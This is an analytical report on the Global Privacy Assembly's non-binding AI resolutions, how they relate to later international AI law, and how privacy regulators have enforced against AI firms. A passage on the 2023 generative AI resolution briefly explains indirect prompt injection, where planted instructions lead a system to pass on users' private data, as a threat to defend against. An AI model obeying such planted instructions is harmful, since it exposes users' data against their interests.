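# The Global Privacy Assembly's influence on AI governance and the criticisms of its non-binding approach

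## The Assembly and its AI texts from 2018 to 2023

The Global Privacy Assembly is the worldwide forum of data protection authorities, which supervise and enforce privacy or data protection law in their jurisdictions. Since 2018 its members have adopted declarations and resolutions on artificial intelligence. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reports that the latest date from a meeting in Brussels in November 2026, where the subjects included the use of AI with children's data in education. All these texts are non-binding, so nobody can order a company or a government to comply with them or penalise it for breaking them. Critics object to this, and also argue that authorities focused on personal data miss most of the risks of the most capable AI systems. The strength of both objections depends largely on who the members are and what they wrote.

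### Members and their powers

Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a face on camera or a chat message that someone could trace to its writer. Under many data protection laws, an organisation may process this information (collect, store or use it) only if it has a legal basis, such as the person's consent. A data protection authority checks whether organisations follow these rules and can act when they do not. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022), which concerns facial recognition, lists members' earlier investigations, fines, enforcement notices and cease-and-desist orders over the technology. The Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023) cites fines that Italy's authority, the Garante, imposed on food delivery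 companies over a scoring system that assigned delivery slots to riders and shut some of them out of work.

Data protection authorities first met as a group in Bonn in 1979 and then in Ottawa, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *History of the Assembly*. The forum was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) until 2019. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) puts its membership at over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries, while the Assembly's home page still gave the number as "more than 130" in 2026.

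The Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) sets five criteria for membership. An applicant must be a public body with a proper foundation in law, and supervising privacy or data protection law must be one of its main tasks. That law must be compatible with the principal international instruments on the subject. The applicant must also have adequate legal powers, and it must be autonomous and independent. Existing members decide on each application. In September 2025, the Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) admitted the authorities of Singapore, Jamaica and Ecuador. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority applied at the same meeting but was not admitted until April 2026, after a period in which members could object.

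### How members adopt a resolution, and why it does not bind

Any member or working group can propose a resolution. The proposer needs at least four co-sponsors, where possible from different regions and legal traditions, and must normally submit the draft eight weeks before the annual meeting so that others can suggest amendments. Members vote in closed session, which only they and official observers may attend. Each country has one vote, even if several of its authorities are members, as in Canada and Germany. Members aim for consensus. If they cannot reach it, a majority of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, is enough. A dissenting member can have its dissent recorded in the resolution. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024) introduced electronic voting as an option, which helps authorities that cannot afford the journey.

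This procedure does not make law. The Assembly has no legal status of its own, and its rules record "no compelling need in the short-term" to give it any. Its members are regulators, who apply their countries' statutes but do not write them. After a vote, the sponsor provides a contact point for a year to answer questions about implementation. The rules encourage but do not require members to tell the Secretariat what they have done at home as a result. In 2024 members assigned a sub-committee to work with sponsors on timely implementation, but still set no sanction for an authority that does nothing. At Jerusalem in 2010, however, members called for an intergovernmental conference to develop a binding international instrument on privacy, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions*.

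Any legal force the Assembly's resolutions have comes from national law. In the annex to the 2022 resolution on facial recognition, members explained that they used "should" to phrase their principles as recommendations, but that many of these are statutory requirements in members' jurisdictions, or that courts and authorities may interpret them that way. Ignoring a resolution is therefore not illegal in itself, though the same conduct may break a law that a member enforces. If no statute covers the point, the resolution is only a request. If a statute is vague, companies get a hint of how their regulator may read it, and if the statute already contains the duty, the resolution mostly repeats it.

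### The 2018 Brussels Declaration

Members discussed AI and robotics in Marrakesh in 2016. Two years later, on 23 October 2018, they adopted the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) in Brussels. Its authors were the French authority (CNIL), the Italian Garante and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority for the EU's own institutions. Fourteen other authorities co-sponsored it. The Declaration has six principles, each with a list of ways to carry it out. One concrete demand from each:

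1. **Fairness and human rights.** Organisations should not use data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it.
2. **Vigilance and accountability.** AI systems should undergo audits, continuous monitoring and impact assessments.
3. **Transparency.** People should always know when they are interacting directly with an AI system.
4. **"Ethics by design".** Developers should assess and document the expected effects on individuals and society at the start of a project.
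5. **Individual rights.** Where the law provides for it, people should be free from solely automated decisions that significantly affect them; elsewhere they should at least have a right to challenge such decisions.
6. **Bias.** Those who automate decisions should take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, up to date and as complete as possible.

Most of these demands in the Declaration don't make clear whether developers, users or legislators should meet them. Members' own commitments were modest. They reaffirmed that they would put resources and new skills into the subject, and they called for international "common governance principles" on AI because its development "may affect all humanity". Intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO have since produced their own AI principles.

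To contribute to that effort, the members set up a permanent Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence (the AI working group) to promote the six principles among governments, companies, standards bodies and citizens. It held its first call in January 2019. According to the ICDPPC's report on the group's first year, *Working Group on Ethics and Data protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 19 delegations and observers had taken part or expressed interest, and the French, Hong Kong and EU authorities were co-chairs. Two of the ten actions in the draft work programme, on AI's environmental impact and on inequality, made some members uneasy because they did not see how to speak on such harms from a data protection perspective. The suggestion was to keep to a few key points within the group's expertise, or to work with regulators who knew those fields.

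The question of scope was there from the start, and outsiders raised it too. A public consultation on the Declaration drew 17 submissions, eight of them from business. All the respondents supported the six principles in general terms. DigitalEurope, an industry association, objected to applying data protection principles to all AI, since some uses involve no personal data. Bitkom, also an industry association, considered AI's effects on groups and society too ambiguous for data protection authorities to assess and wanted them not to try. Eight Latin American NGOs took the opposite view in a joint submission. They wrote that biased databases in their region were helping to identify the parts of a city where crime was supposedly most likely, a practice that affects whole neighbourhoods.

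Participants raised the other criticism in June 2019, at a round table in Tunis between members of the group and eight outside organisations. They wanted the authorities to enforce existing law properly and to follow efforts to find out whether dedicated legal instruments on AI could be more effective than non-binding principles.

### More specific demands: accountability, facial recognition and employment

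In October 2020 members turned one of the Declaration's principles into a checklist. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists twelve measures for organisations that develop or use AI. They should assess the impact on human rights beforehand, test the system for accuracy and bias, and keep records of both. They should explain automated decisions on request, identify an accountable person who can trigger human intervention, and set up a channel for whistleblowers. They should also be ready to demonstrate all this to a data protection authority. It is now clear who should act, but members only urged organisations "to consider implementing" the measures.

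A survey of 38 members in the explanatory note helps explain the caution. Of these members, 68% had no laws or guidelines specific to accountability in the use of AI, and the same share thought legislative change was the most important thing governments could do. Although most also rated it important to hold organisations liable when an AI system's design or operation fails, the twelve measures do not include liability. Members called on one another to work with organisations and promote accountability, and encouraged governments to consider amending data protection law where it was unclear, but no authority promised to open a case.

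In a separate resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly (2020) undertook to draft principles on facial recognition. More than 120 authorities adopted them in October 2022, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The principles have six conventional headings: lawful basis; reasonableness, necessity and proportionality; human rights; transparency; accountability; and the general data protection principles. An annex gives detailed guidance on applying them. Under it, an organisation should decide whether it needs facial recognition before buying a system, so that money already spent does not influence the decision, and convenience does not count as need. A sign at the entrance will generally not be sufficient notice. Police should treat a match as a potential lead, not as conclusive evidence. If a face matches nobody in the database, the organisation should generally delete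 the template immediately.

Members took no common position on whether to ban the technology in public places, as one would expect from a body that seeks consensus. Instead, they told organisations to "be aware" that several authorities, including all those in the European Economic Area, had proposed bans. Members also resolved to promote the principles to outside groups and to review how developers and users applied them, with a report due at the 2023 meeting.

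That meeting, in Bermuda in October 2023, produced seven resolutions, according to CNIL's *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023). Two were about AI. The one on employment has thirteen points and covers recruitment, monitoring, management and dismissal. Members doubted that consent works as a legal basis here, since an employee or applicant may be in no position to refuse. They wanted workers to have access to a "recorded, meaningful human review" of employment decisions made with AI, and wanted employers to inform workers and unions in detail before installing such systems. They also went further on prohibition than in 2022, stating in the preamble, now as the position of the whole Assembly, that using AI to infer a person's emotions at work should be prohibited in most cases. In the operative part, which is milder, members urged organisations to take the thirteen points into account, called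 on one another to help organisations do so, and agreed to update a survey when appropriate.

### The 2023 resolution on generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images or sound, and developers train them on very large datasets that often include personal data. In July 2023, the AI working group said it was drafting a resolution on them because companies were releasing such systems to the public, often "without any pre-deployment assessment" (Global Privacy Assembly, *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). By October, the wording had softened to "insufficient" assessment. The EDPS sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), with nineteen co-sponsors from Argentina to Japan.

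Members based the Assembly's 2023 resolution on generative AI on nine principles, almost all of them older than the technology. The resolution addresses developers, providers (who put a system on the market) and deployers (who use it in their own products or work).

| Principle | One demand on companies |
|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Have a legal basis for using personal data, even if the data is publicly accessible |
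| Purpose and use limitation | Process personal data only for specific, legitimate purposes, within people's reasonable expectations |
| Data minimisation | Train on personal data only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after an impact assessment |
| Accuracy | Filter out false or misleading data, and make no premature claims about a system's accuracy |
| Transparency | Document where datasets come from and how the company filtered or changed them |
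| Security | Add protections against attacks specific to generative AI |
| Privacy by design and default | Carry out an impact assessment at every stage, including after any major change in what the system can do |
| Rights of data subjects | Let people see, correct and erase their data, where the law gives them these rights |
| Accountability | Keep technical documentation from which authorities can check compliance |

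The principle on lawful basis is the most precise. Where the law requires a legal basis, companies must identify one at the outset for each of four kinds of processing: the collection of data to develop the system; the datasets for training, validation and testing; people's interactions with the system; and the content it generates. The separation matters because different people and uses are involved. For example, a company might copy a web page that mentions a doctor and train a chatbot on it. A patient then types in symptoms, and the chatbot produces a false statement about the doctor. The patient may have consented to the use of the conversation, but that consent cannot cover the collection of the doctor's data, its use in training or its reproduction in the output.

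Other principles are less detailed. For instance, members listed a right to erase personal data but gave no guidance on how a company would remove one person's data from a model already trained on it.

Several of the resolution's demands go beyond classic privacy. Under lawful basis, developers must establish that their systems are "both legal and safe" before launch. Taken at face value, this is a large claim for data protection authorities to make, since a system can be unsafe without mishandling anyone's data. But the resolution does not define "safe", set a test for it, or name a body to which developers must prove it. The closest thing to a procedure is the documentation under accountability, which is meant to let authorities assess compliance with data protection and privacy requirements. Companies must also not develop or operate generative AI whose use is illegal or which has considerable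 potential for unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment.

The members' demand for external audits was somewhat more specific. They wanted outsiders to be able to assess independently how a model works, test its outputs for inaccuracy and bias, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They did not settle who would choose the auditors, how much access the auditors would get, or whether anyone would have to follow the recommendations.

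On security, members named attacks that regulators hardly discussed when the 2018 Declaration was written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and a system that reads it treats them as commands and might then pass on a user's private information. A model inversion attack extracts personal data from the model's training set. Members said companies must have effective measures against both kinds of attack, among other things. Companies should also assess and reduce the risk that people misuse their systems to make deepfakes or write phishing messages, and give priority to the root causes. Members of the working group had hesitated over the environment in 2019, but it now appears under data minimisation, which says companies should aim to cut energy consumption, partly by relying on less data.

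The resolution is much firmer in tone than the 2020 one, using "must" and "shall" where members had earlier urged companies "to consider". The stronger wording does not change its legal status, and several of the firmest sentences apply only as far as national law already does. In the closing list of resolves, members only "call on" companies to build responsible and trustworthy technology and "encourage" them to train their staff.

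Members held themselves to stricter terms, committing to ensure that data protection law, including the applicable principles and rights in the resolution, is applied and enforced for generative AI. Neither the Declaration nor the 2020 accountability text contains this commitment. Members also committed to collaborate and share developments through the AI working group, and called on one another to coordinate enforcement. They set no timetable for any of this, and for follow-up they promised only to "consider" an interim report in 2024 and further resolutions in 2025.

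## How the resolutions relate to the OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe and EU texts

In their 2018 Declaration, the Assembly's members called for common international principles on AI. Within six years governments had adopted four major texts: the OECD AI Principles (2019), the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) and the EU AI Act (2024). All four protect privacy and provide for some oversight of AI, as the Declaration had done. There is little evidence that the Declaration was their source, even though it came first. The clearest borrowing is in the Assembly's 2025 resolutions, which draw on the OECD and EU texts.

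### Legal force and status

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and last revised them in May 2024. They are part of a non-binding Recommendation. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to carry it out, but companies have no legal duties under it. The Principles list privacy and data protection, alongside non-discrimination and labour rights, among the values that organisations should respect throughout an AI system's life. The list could be short because the OECD has had separate Privacy Guidelines since 1980. The AI Principles are still in use. In a statement from New Delhi, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, 2026) described its mission as "grounded in the OECD AI Principles".

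UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, decided to make its AI text non-binding before drafting it. According to the preamble, its General Conference asked in November 2019 for a standard-setting instrument "in the form of a recommendation". All 193 member states adopted the recommendation two years later. It is addressed mainly to governments and goes further on privacy than the OECD's principles. Under it, states should set up data protection frameworks backed by the courts, and algorithmic systems should undergo privacy impact assessments.

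The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention is a treaty open to countries outside Europe, and it legally binds only those that ratify it. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other private companies, but has some choice in how. Parties must ensure that people's data are protected under existing national and international law, so the convention adds few privacy rules of its own. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU's participation was still under discussion in March 2026, when the European Parliament issued a press release on it.

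Only the AI Act puts legal duties directly on companies. It covers those that sell or use AI in the EU, including foreign ones, and regulators can fine them. It leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in place, so a company that processes personal data with AI has to comply with both. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

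### Human control in five texts

The OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe and EU texts all address human control in some way, so it is a good topic to examine for any influence from the Assembly.

| Text | What it provides | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly's Declaration (2018) | Enough information about AI systems "to enable overall human control" | Not specified |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination"; since 2024, "human agency and oversight" | Organisations and people that develop or operate AI |
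| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | A person or legal entity always bears responsibility; as a rule, no AI system takes life and death decisions | Mainly governments |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | "Adequate transparency and oversight requirements", suited to the context and risks | States that ratify |
| AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | People can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use | Companies that develop the system |

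The five texts share a theme but little wording, and they do not all mean the same thing by control. In the Declaration, control depends on transparency, so people need to know what a system is for and what it does. UNESCO's member states were more concerned with responsibility. They accepted that people may hand a task to AI for efficiency, as long as humans remain accountable for the outcome. The convention's article on oversight does not specify that the oversight must be human.

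Article 14 is much more concrete. The developer must build the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

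The texts may be similar because the Assembly influenced the later drafters, because they all derive from older privacy law, or because the same officials worked on several of them.

One sign of influence would be a distinctive phrase from the Declaration reappearing in later texts, but none of the later provisions repeats "overall human control". The AI Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, instead cite the ethics guidelines that an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The first of the group's seven requirements was "human agency and oversight", a phrase that the OECD also adopted in 2024. The guidelines show that a non-binding text did help to shape binding AI law, but they came from the Commission's advisers rather than the Assembly.

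Older privacy law explains more. Article 22 of the GDPR, which began to apply five months before the Declaration, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows an exception, people can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. EU law has had a version of this right since 1995. The Declaration's principle on individual rights closely resembles Article 22, and the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) lists the same three entitlements. European authorities' prominence in the AI working group may have strengthened the resemblance. In 2021 the Global Privacy Assembly reported that one of the group's draft papers had a "Eurocentric approach", which its own drafters named as its main problem,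 and that no countries from the Global South were taking part in the work.

However, not all of Article 14 comes from privacy law. If a company uses software to reject job applicants, the GDPR may entitle a rejected applicant to have a person reconsider the decision. Article 14 instead requires the software's developer to give the recruiter the means to notice a bad recommendation and override it, whether or not any applicant complains. The duty also applies to high-risk systems that process no personal data, such as some safety components in power or water networks. This part of the Act draws more on EU product safety law, which requires a manufacturer to make a machine safe before selling it.

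By 2025 members of the Assembly were drawing on the newer texts. In the oversight resolution they cited the OECD Recommendation and paraphrased a passage on misuse that dates from its 2024 revision. They did not name the AI Act, noting only that "some AI legislation" treats human oversight as necessary, but several of their terms match it. Under the Act, organisations that use high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Members urged organisations to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training, resources" and awareness of the context. They also called for appropriate human-machine interfaces and warned of automation bias, as Article 14 of the Act does. Some of this vocabulary is common among specialists, so each match alone is weak evidence, but together the matches suggest that members had the Act, which had already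 been adopted, in mind.

### Contacts between the forums

According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Representation at Meetings of International Organisations*, one of its working groups recommended observer status at such organisations as "a practical means to influence international data protection policy formulation". In 2008, members authorised the Assembly to seek this status at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and it is now an observer at both. UNESCO is not listed among the organisations where the Assembly has observer status. In June 2021, the Assembly held joint workshops with the OECD and the UN's independent expert on privacy, which the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Annual Report* (2021) describes as the first of their kind.

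The Global Privacy Assembly lists the European Commission (since 2013) and the Council of Europe (since 2015) as observers at its meetings, where they could exchange ideas with members. The week members adopted the Declaration, an expert presented the Council of Europe's work on AI and data protection at a side event in Brussels, according to the Council of Europe's *Annual global conference of data protection authorities* (2018).

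In July 2021, the AI working group's observers included the Council of Europe but not the OECD, which had adopted its principles two years earlier. The OECD was on the list by July 2023, according to the Global Privacy Assembly, too late to affect the original principles but in time for the 2024 revision. UNESCO appears in none of the group's lists from 2021, 2023, 2024 or 2025, although the Global Privacy Assembly's *DEWG Annual Report 2025* (2025) names it as an observer in the working group on digital education. The Council of Europe had the best opportunity of the three to draw on the AI group's work, because it was an observer throughout the negotiation of its convention and co-sponsored the Assembly's 2023 resolution on generative AI during those talks. However, observer status does not show that any of these bodies used what they heard in the group.

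The working group itself did little to promote its texts. In 2021 the Global Privacy Assembly reported "no direct outreach activities" by the group that year, but in the same report it promised that the group would "continue" its outreach, with a focus on international organisations and civil society. It repeated the sentence about the lack of outreach in 2023. Both reports added that several members had spoken about the group's work at public events and in exchanges with governments. The 2024 and 2025 reports have no section on outreach. The only approaches the Assembly records for 2025 are to its other working groups, to look for overlaps in their plans.

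Limited capacity is one likely reason. The group met three times in 2024 and twice in the first half of 2025. According to the Global Privacy Assembly, a lack of resources in 2024 left the group with fewer contributors than it wanted for a report on generative AI, and two of the four items in its work plan had no leader. Its stated ambitions for legislation were also modest. In both 2021 and 2023, it expected to spend its next phase "monitoring" the initiatives of governments and international bodies.

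Individual authorities had better access than the Assembly. The EDPS, one of the Declaration's three authors, advises the EU's legislators and is entitled to give its views on their proposals, according to the EDPS's *International Organisations Workshop 2026*. In June 2021 it issued a joint opinion on the draft AI Act with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The opinion is a documented submission to the drafters, but the two bodies made it under EU law and in their own names. If ideas from the Declaration reached the AI Act, they more likely did so this way than through the working group.

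Some officials work in several forums. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025), from a November 2025 meeting of its AI committee, includes staff from the Italian, Spanish and Georgian data protection authorities and three people from the EDPS. Italy's only listed delegate was the head of the AI department at the Garante, another of the Declaration's authors. But most countries sent people from ministries, and the meeting took place more than a year after the convention was complete, so the list doesn't show who wrote the text.

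The OECD provides similar evidence. An official of Israel's privacy authority co-chaired its expert group on AI, data and privacy in 2024. The steering group included a member of Norway's data protection authority and Yordanka Ivanova of the European Commission, whom the Council of Europe lists among the AI Office's staff at the November 2025 meeting. Even so, the OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) found that the AI and privacy policy communities tended to work "separately, without much co-operation". They also understood some of the same words differently, including "fairness" and "transparency", so two texts may use the same word without agreeing on what a company has to do. These findings weaken the explanation based on shared officials.

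The ties are closer among privacy specialists. Beatriz de Anchorena heads Argentina's data protection authority, which belongs to the AI working group, and chairs the committee of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, according to the EDPS and Council of Europe's *Data Protection Day 2027*. The Council of Europe reported that the Assembly gave her an award in 2025 and that the committee congratulated her on it. The Assembly's texts and the AI convention both draw partly on Convention 108.

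### Who cites whom

The oversight resolution refers to the OECD, and the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) describes the Council of Europe's AI convention and Convention 108+, the updated version of the 1981 treaty, as "complementary tools" for protecting fundamental rights. Members also resolved to engage with the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN to promote their principles on AI training data. By then all four instruments were complete, so any effect would have to come through revisions or how governments apply them.

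Citations in the other direction come mainly from data protection authorities. The G7 countries' authorities met in Rome in October 2024 and, in a statement published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, listed the Assembly's texts on AI ethics, facial recognition, generative AI and employment as evidence of their profession's experience. A year later, the Assembly's members cited that statement in their resolution on training data to support their own role, so the authorities were to some extent vouching for one another.

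The binding texts cite sources other than the Assembly. The AI convention's preamble gives Convention 108 as an example of a source of privacy rights, and the AI Act's recitals refer to the Commission's expert group for ethical principles. A missing citation does not rule out influence, because an official can carry an idea from one meeting to the next without crediting anyone. But crediting the Assembly with a particular provision requires other evidence, such as a draft that changed after Assembly members intervened.

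### Data protection authorities and the AI Office under the AI Act

The AI Act also sets how much power the Assembly's European members have over AI. In a 2021 joint opinion, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board asked for data protection authorities to be the national supervisors for the whole Act. The legislators granted only part of this request.

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems on the market comply with the Act and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. For most systems, a country may appoint its data protection authority but does not have to. For high-risk systems in sensitive public areas, including policing, migration, the courts and elections, it must appoint the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The EDPS is the market surveillance authority for the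 EU's own institutions, and now describes itself as their "data protection and AI authority".

Even where another body is in charge, data protection authorities can, as protectors of fundamental rights, obtain documentation that companies keep under the Act when the authorities' work requires it. Police forces must also report to them on certain uses of facial recognition.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026). The Commission can request information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines. The AI Act gives data protection authorities no equivalent powers over these models.

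Data protection authorities keep their powers under the GDPR. If a company trains a chatbot on personal data from the web, an authority can investigate whether the company had a legal basis and can order it to stop the processing. The AI Office can examine whether the same company has documented the model properly and, if the model is among the most capable, whether the company has dealt with the risk of large-scale harm. Data protection authorities generally cannot open a case about a danger that does not involve personal data, such as a model's ability to help someone attack a power grid.

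## Use of the resolutions in enforcement since 2023, and the criticism that they do not bind

A data protection authority might use one of the Assembly's resolutions in four ways:

- as the legal ground of a decision, which is impossible because a resolution creates no duty;
- as support for its interpretation of an unclear statute;
- as advice to organisations, in guidance or a press release;
- as a reason to coordinate an investigation with authorities abroad.

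In the main cases against AI companies since 2023, authorities relied on national or EU law. Some have recommended the resolutions to the public, and dozens have issued joint statements through the Assembly. But there is little evidence that the resolutions affected how any authority interpreted its own law.

### The ChatGPT cases in Italy and Canada

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first, ordering OpenAI in March 2023 to stop offering ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about a month later, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told users enough about it. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm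 ADVANT Nctm, explains that the Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of a data breach. All three alleged violations concern duties under the GDPR. The Garante began its investigation more than six months before the Assembly adopted its resolution on generative AI, so the resolution can't have prompted it.

The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judges decided that the Garante had no jurisdiction over OpenAI, so they did not examine whether the company had broken the law. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) argues that their reasoning exposes a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. A resolution could not have saved the fine, because an agreement among regulators cannot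 give one of them jurisdiction that it lacks in law.

The Canadian case is better evidence on interpretation, because the authorities explained their reasoning at length. In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), the result of a three-year investigation. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. The four authorities found that OpenAI had collected too much personal data from the web, including from social media and discussion forums, without valid consent, and had launched ChatGPT without first establishing how accurate its statements about people were. They made recommendations but imposed no fine. OpenAI disputed the findings but agreed to some further changes.

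Each authority applied its own statute. When they analyzed OpenAI's purposes and its use of web data, they cited court rulings, their own guidance and two papers from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), but none of the Assembly's texts.

They did refer to non-binding sources. On data retention, for example, they cited principles on generative AI that Canada's privacy authorities had adopted in December 2023. A footnote in *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026), the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's edition of the same report, explains that these principles are not legally binding but derive from Canadian statutes, and that the law requires many of the things they say organisations "should" do. The Assembly's members had explained their facial recognition principles in almost the same way. The Canadian principles came seven weeks after the Assembly's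 resolution on generative AI, but the timing alone does not show that the resolution influenced them.

Two of the Canadian authorities' points resemble the Assembly's 2023 resolution. The Assembly's members wanted a separate legal basis for each kind of processing, and the authorities examined consent separately for web data, users' chats and the chatbot's answers. However, a simpler explanation than the resolution's influence is that the authorities' statutes already distinguish between collecting, using and disclosing personal data.

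The other resemblance concerns default settings. Quebec's law requires services with privacy settings to apply the most protective one automatically, and Quebec's authority concluded that OpenAI broke this rule by training on users' chats unless they opted out. The authority cited a 2011 paper by Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, to explain privacy by design, the principle behind the rule. The Assembly's members adopted a resolution on privacy by design in Jerusalem in 2010 and included the idea again in 2023. The authority cited neither text on this point, though both were relevant.

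The investigation also addressed how to erase one person's data from a trained model, a problem that members had left open in 2023. OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that it has no record of which data changed which part of a model. It therefore blocks the person's data from appearing in answers and filters it out of future training. The authorities found this inadequate for the two older models, partly because OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. The federal commissioner accepted the approach for current models, given the technical difficulty and a new tool that masks private people's details before training. A company can learn much more about what a regulator will accept from this decision than from the resolution.

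### DeepSeek, Clearview AI, Grok and private messages

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek under the country's own data protection statute in 2025, a few months before the Assembly met in Seoul. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February on the commission's recommendation. In April the commission found that the company had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent, and recommended that it have the transferred prompts deleted. The app returned to Korean app stores that month.

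Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs copied from the web. Authorities in several countries had already acted against it when the Assembly adopted its facial recognition principles in 2022. Members cited earlier cases involving the technology, so experience from enforcement informed the principles.

The later Clearview cases also rest on domestic or EU law, and some are still in the courts. The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million under the GDPR in 2024, a decision that Clearview called unenforceable. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in 2025. British Columbia's Court of Appeal confirmed in 2026 that the province's authority had jurisdiction over Clearview. The company's request for the Supreme Court of Canada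 to hear the case was still pending in May, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta. An Alberta court struck out part of that province's definition of publicly available information, and an appeal was also pending.

In early 2026, users of the social network X made sexualised images of real people with its chatbot, Grok. Authorities in Canada, the UK and Ireland opened or widened investigations in January and February, each under its own data protection law.

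The most recent case concerns AI agents, systems that can act for a user inside an email or messaging account, and it involved no formal decision. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that such agents can reach. These would have included messages from people who had not agreed to this and had only written to someone with an agent. The Commission told the companies that the practice would breach the GDPR, and after talks they committed not to do it. The Commission also announced that it would take further action where necessary. It did not mention the Assembly, although the Assembly's members had adopted a resolution on AI training data in 2025.

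### Recommendations and joint statements

Authorities use the resolutions more readily when they address the public. PrivCom, Bermuda's privacy regulator, summarised the two AI resolutions of 2025 on its website and advised all organisations to follow the practices in them. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario announced the two AI resolutions of 2023 in *IPC joins international regulators in support of resolutions on artificial intelligence* and added that such international efforts "inform and support" its work, without giving an example. Both regulators had co-sponsored the resolutions they were promoting. The same advice would be stronger evidence of the resolutions' influence if it came from authorities that had no part in drafting them.

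The Assembly has had a more visible role in coordination, mostly through its International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group. In August 2023, twelve authorities from this group published a joint statement on data scraping, the automated copying of large amounts of website data. They sent it to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X. They wrote that personal data on a public page is still subject to privacy law in most countries, so the companies had to protect it from unlawful scraping. They suggested limiting how many profiles one account can visit per hour, detecting bots and taking legal action against scrapers, and they asked the companies to explain what they were doing to protect the data.

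Sixteen authorities signed a concluding statement in October 2024, after exchanges with companies and an industry group. The companies generally reported that they already used many of the measures suggested in the first statement, but their reports do not show how many they introduced because of it. The authorities added that a platform that trains an AI model on its own users' personal data has to comply with privacy law, just as an outside scraper does. The first statement came out two months before the Assembly's resolution on generative AI, so the resolution did not influence it.

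The same working group coordinated a larger statement on 23 February 2026 about AI systems that make realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge or consent. The statement represents the position of 61 authorities, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, and the EDPB's chair signed it on the Board's behalf. The ICO, the UK regulator, noted in *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026) that the signatories were especially worried about children.

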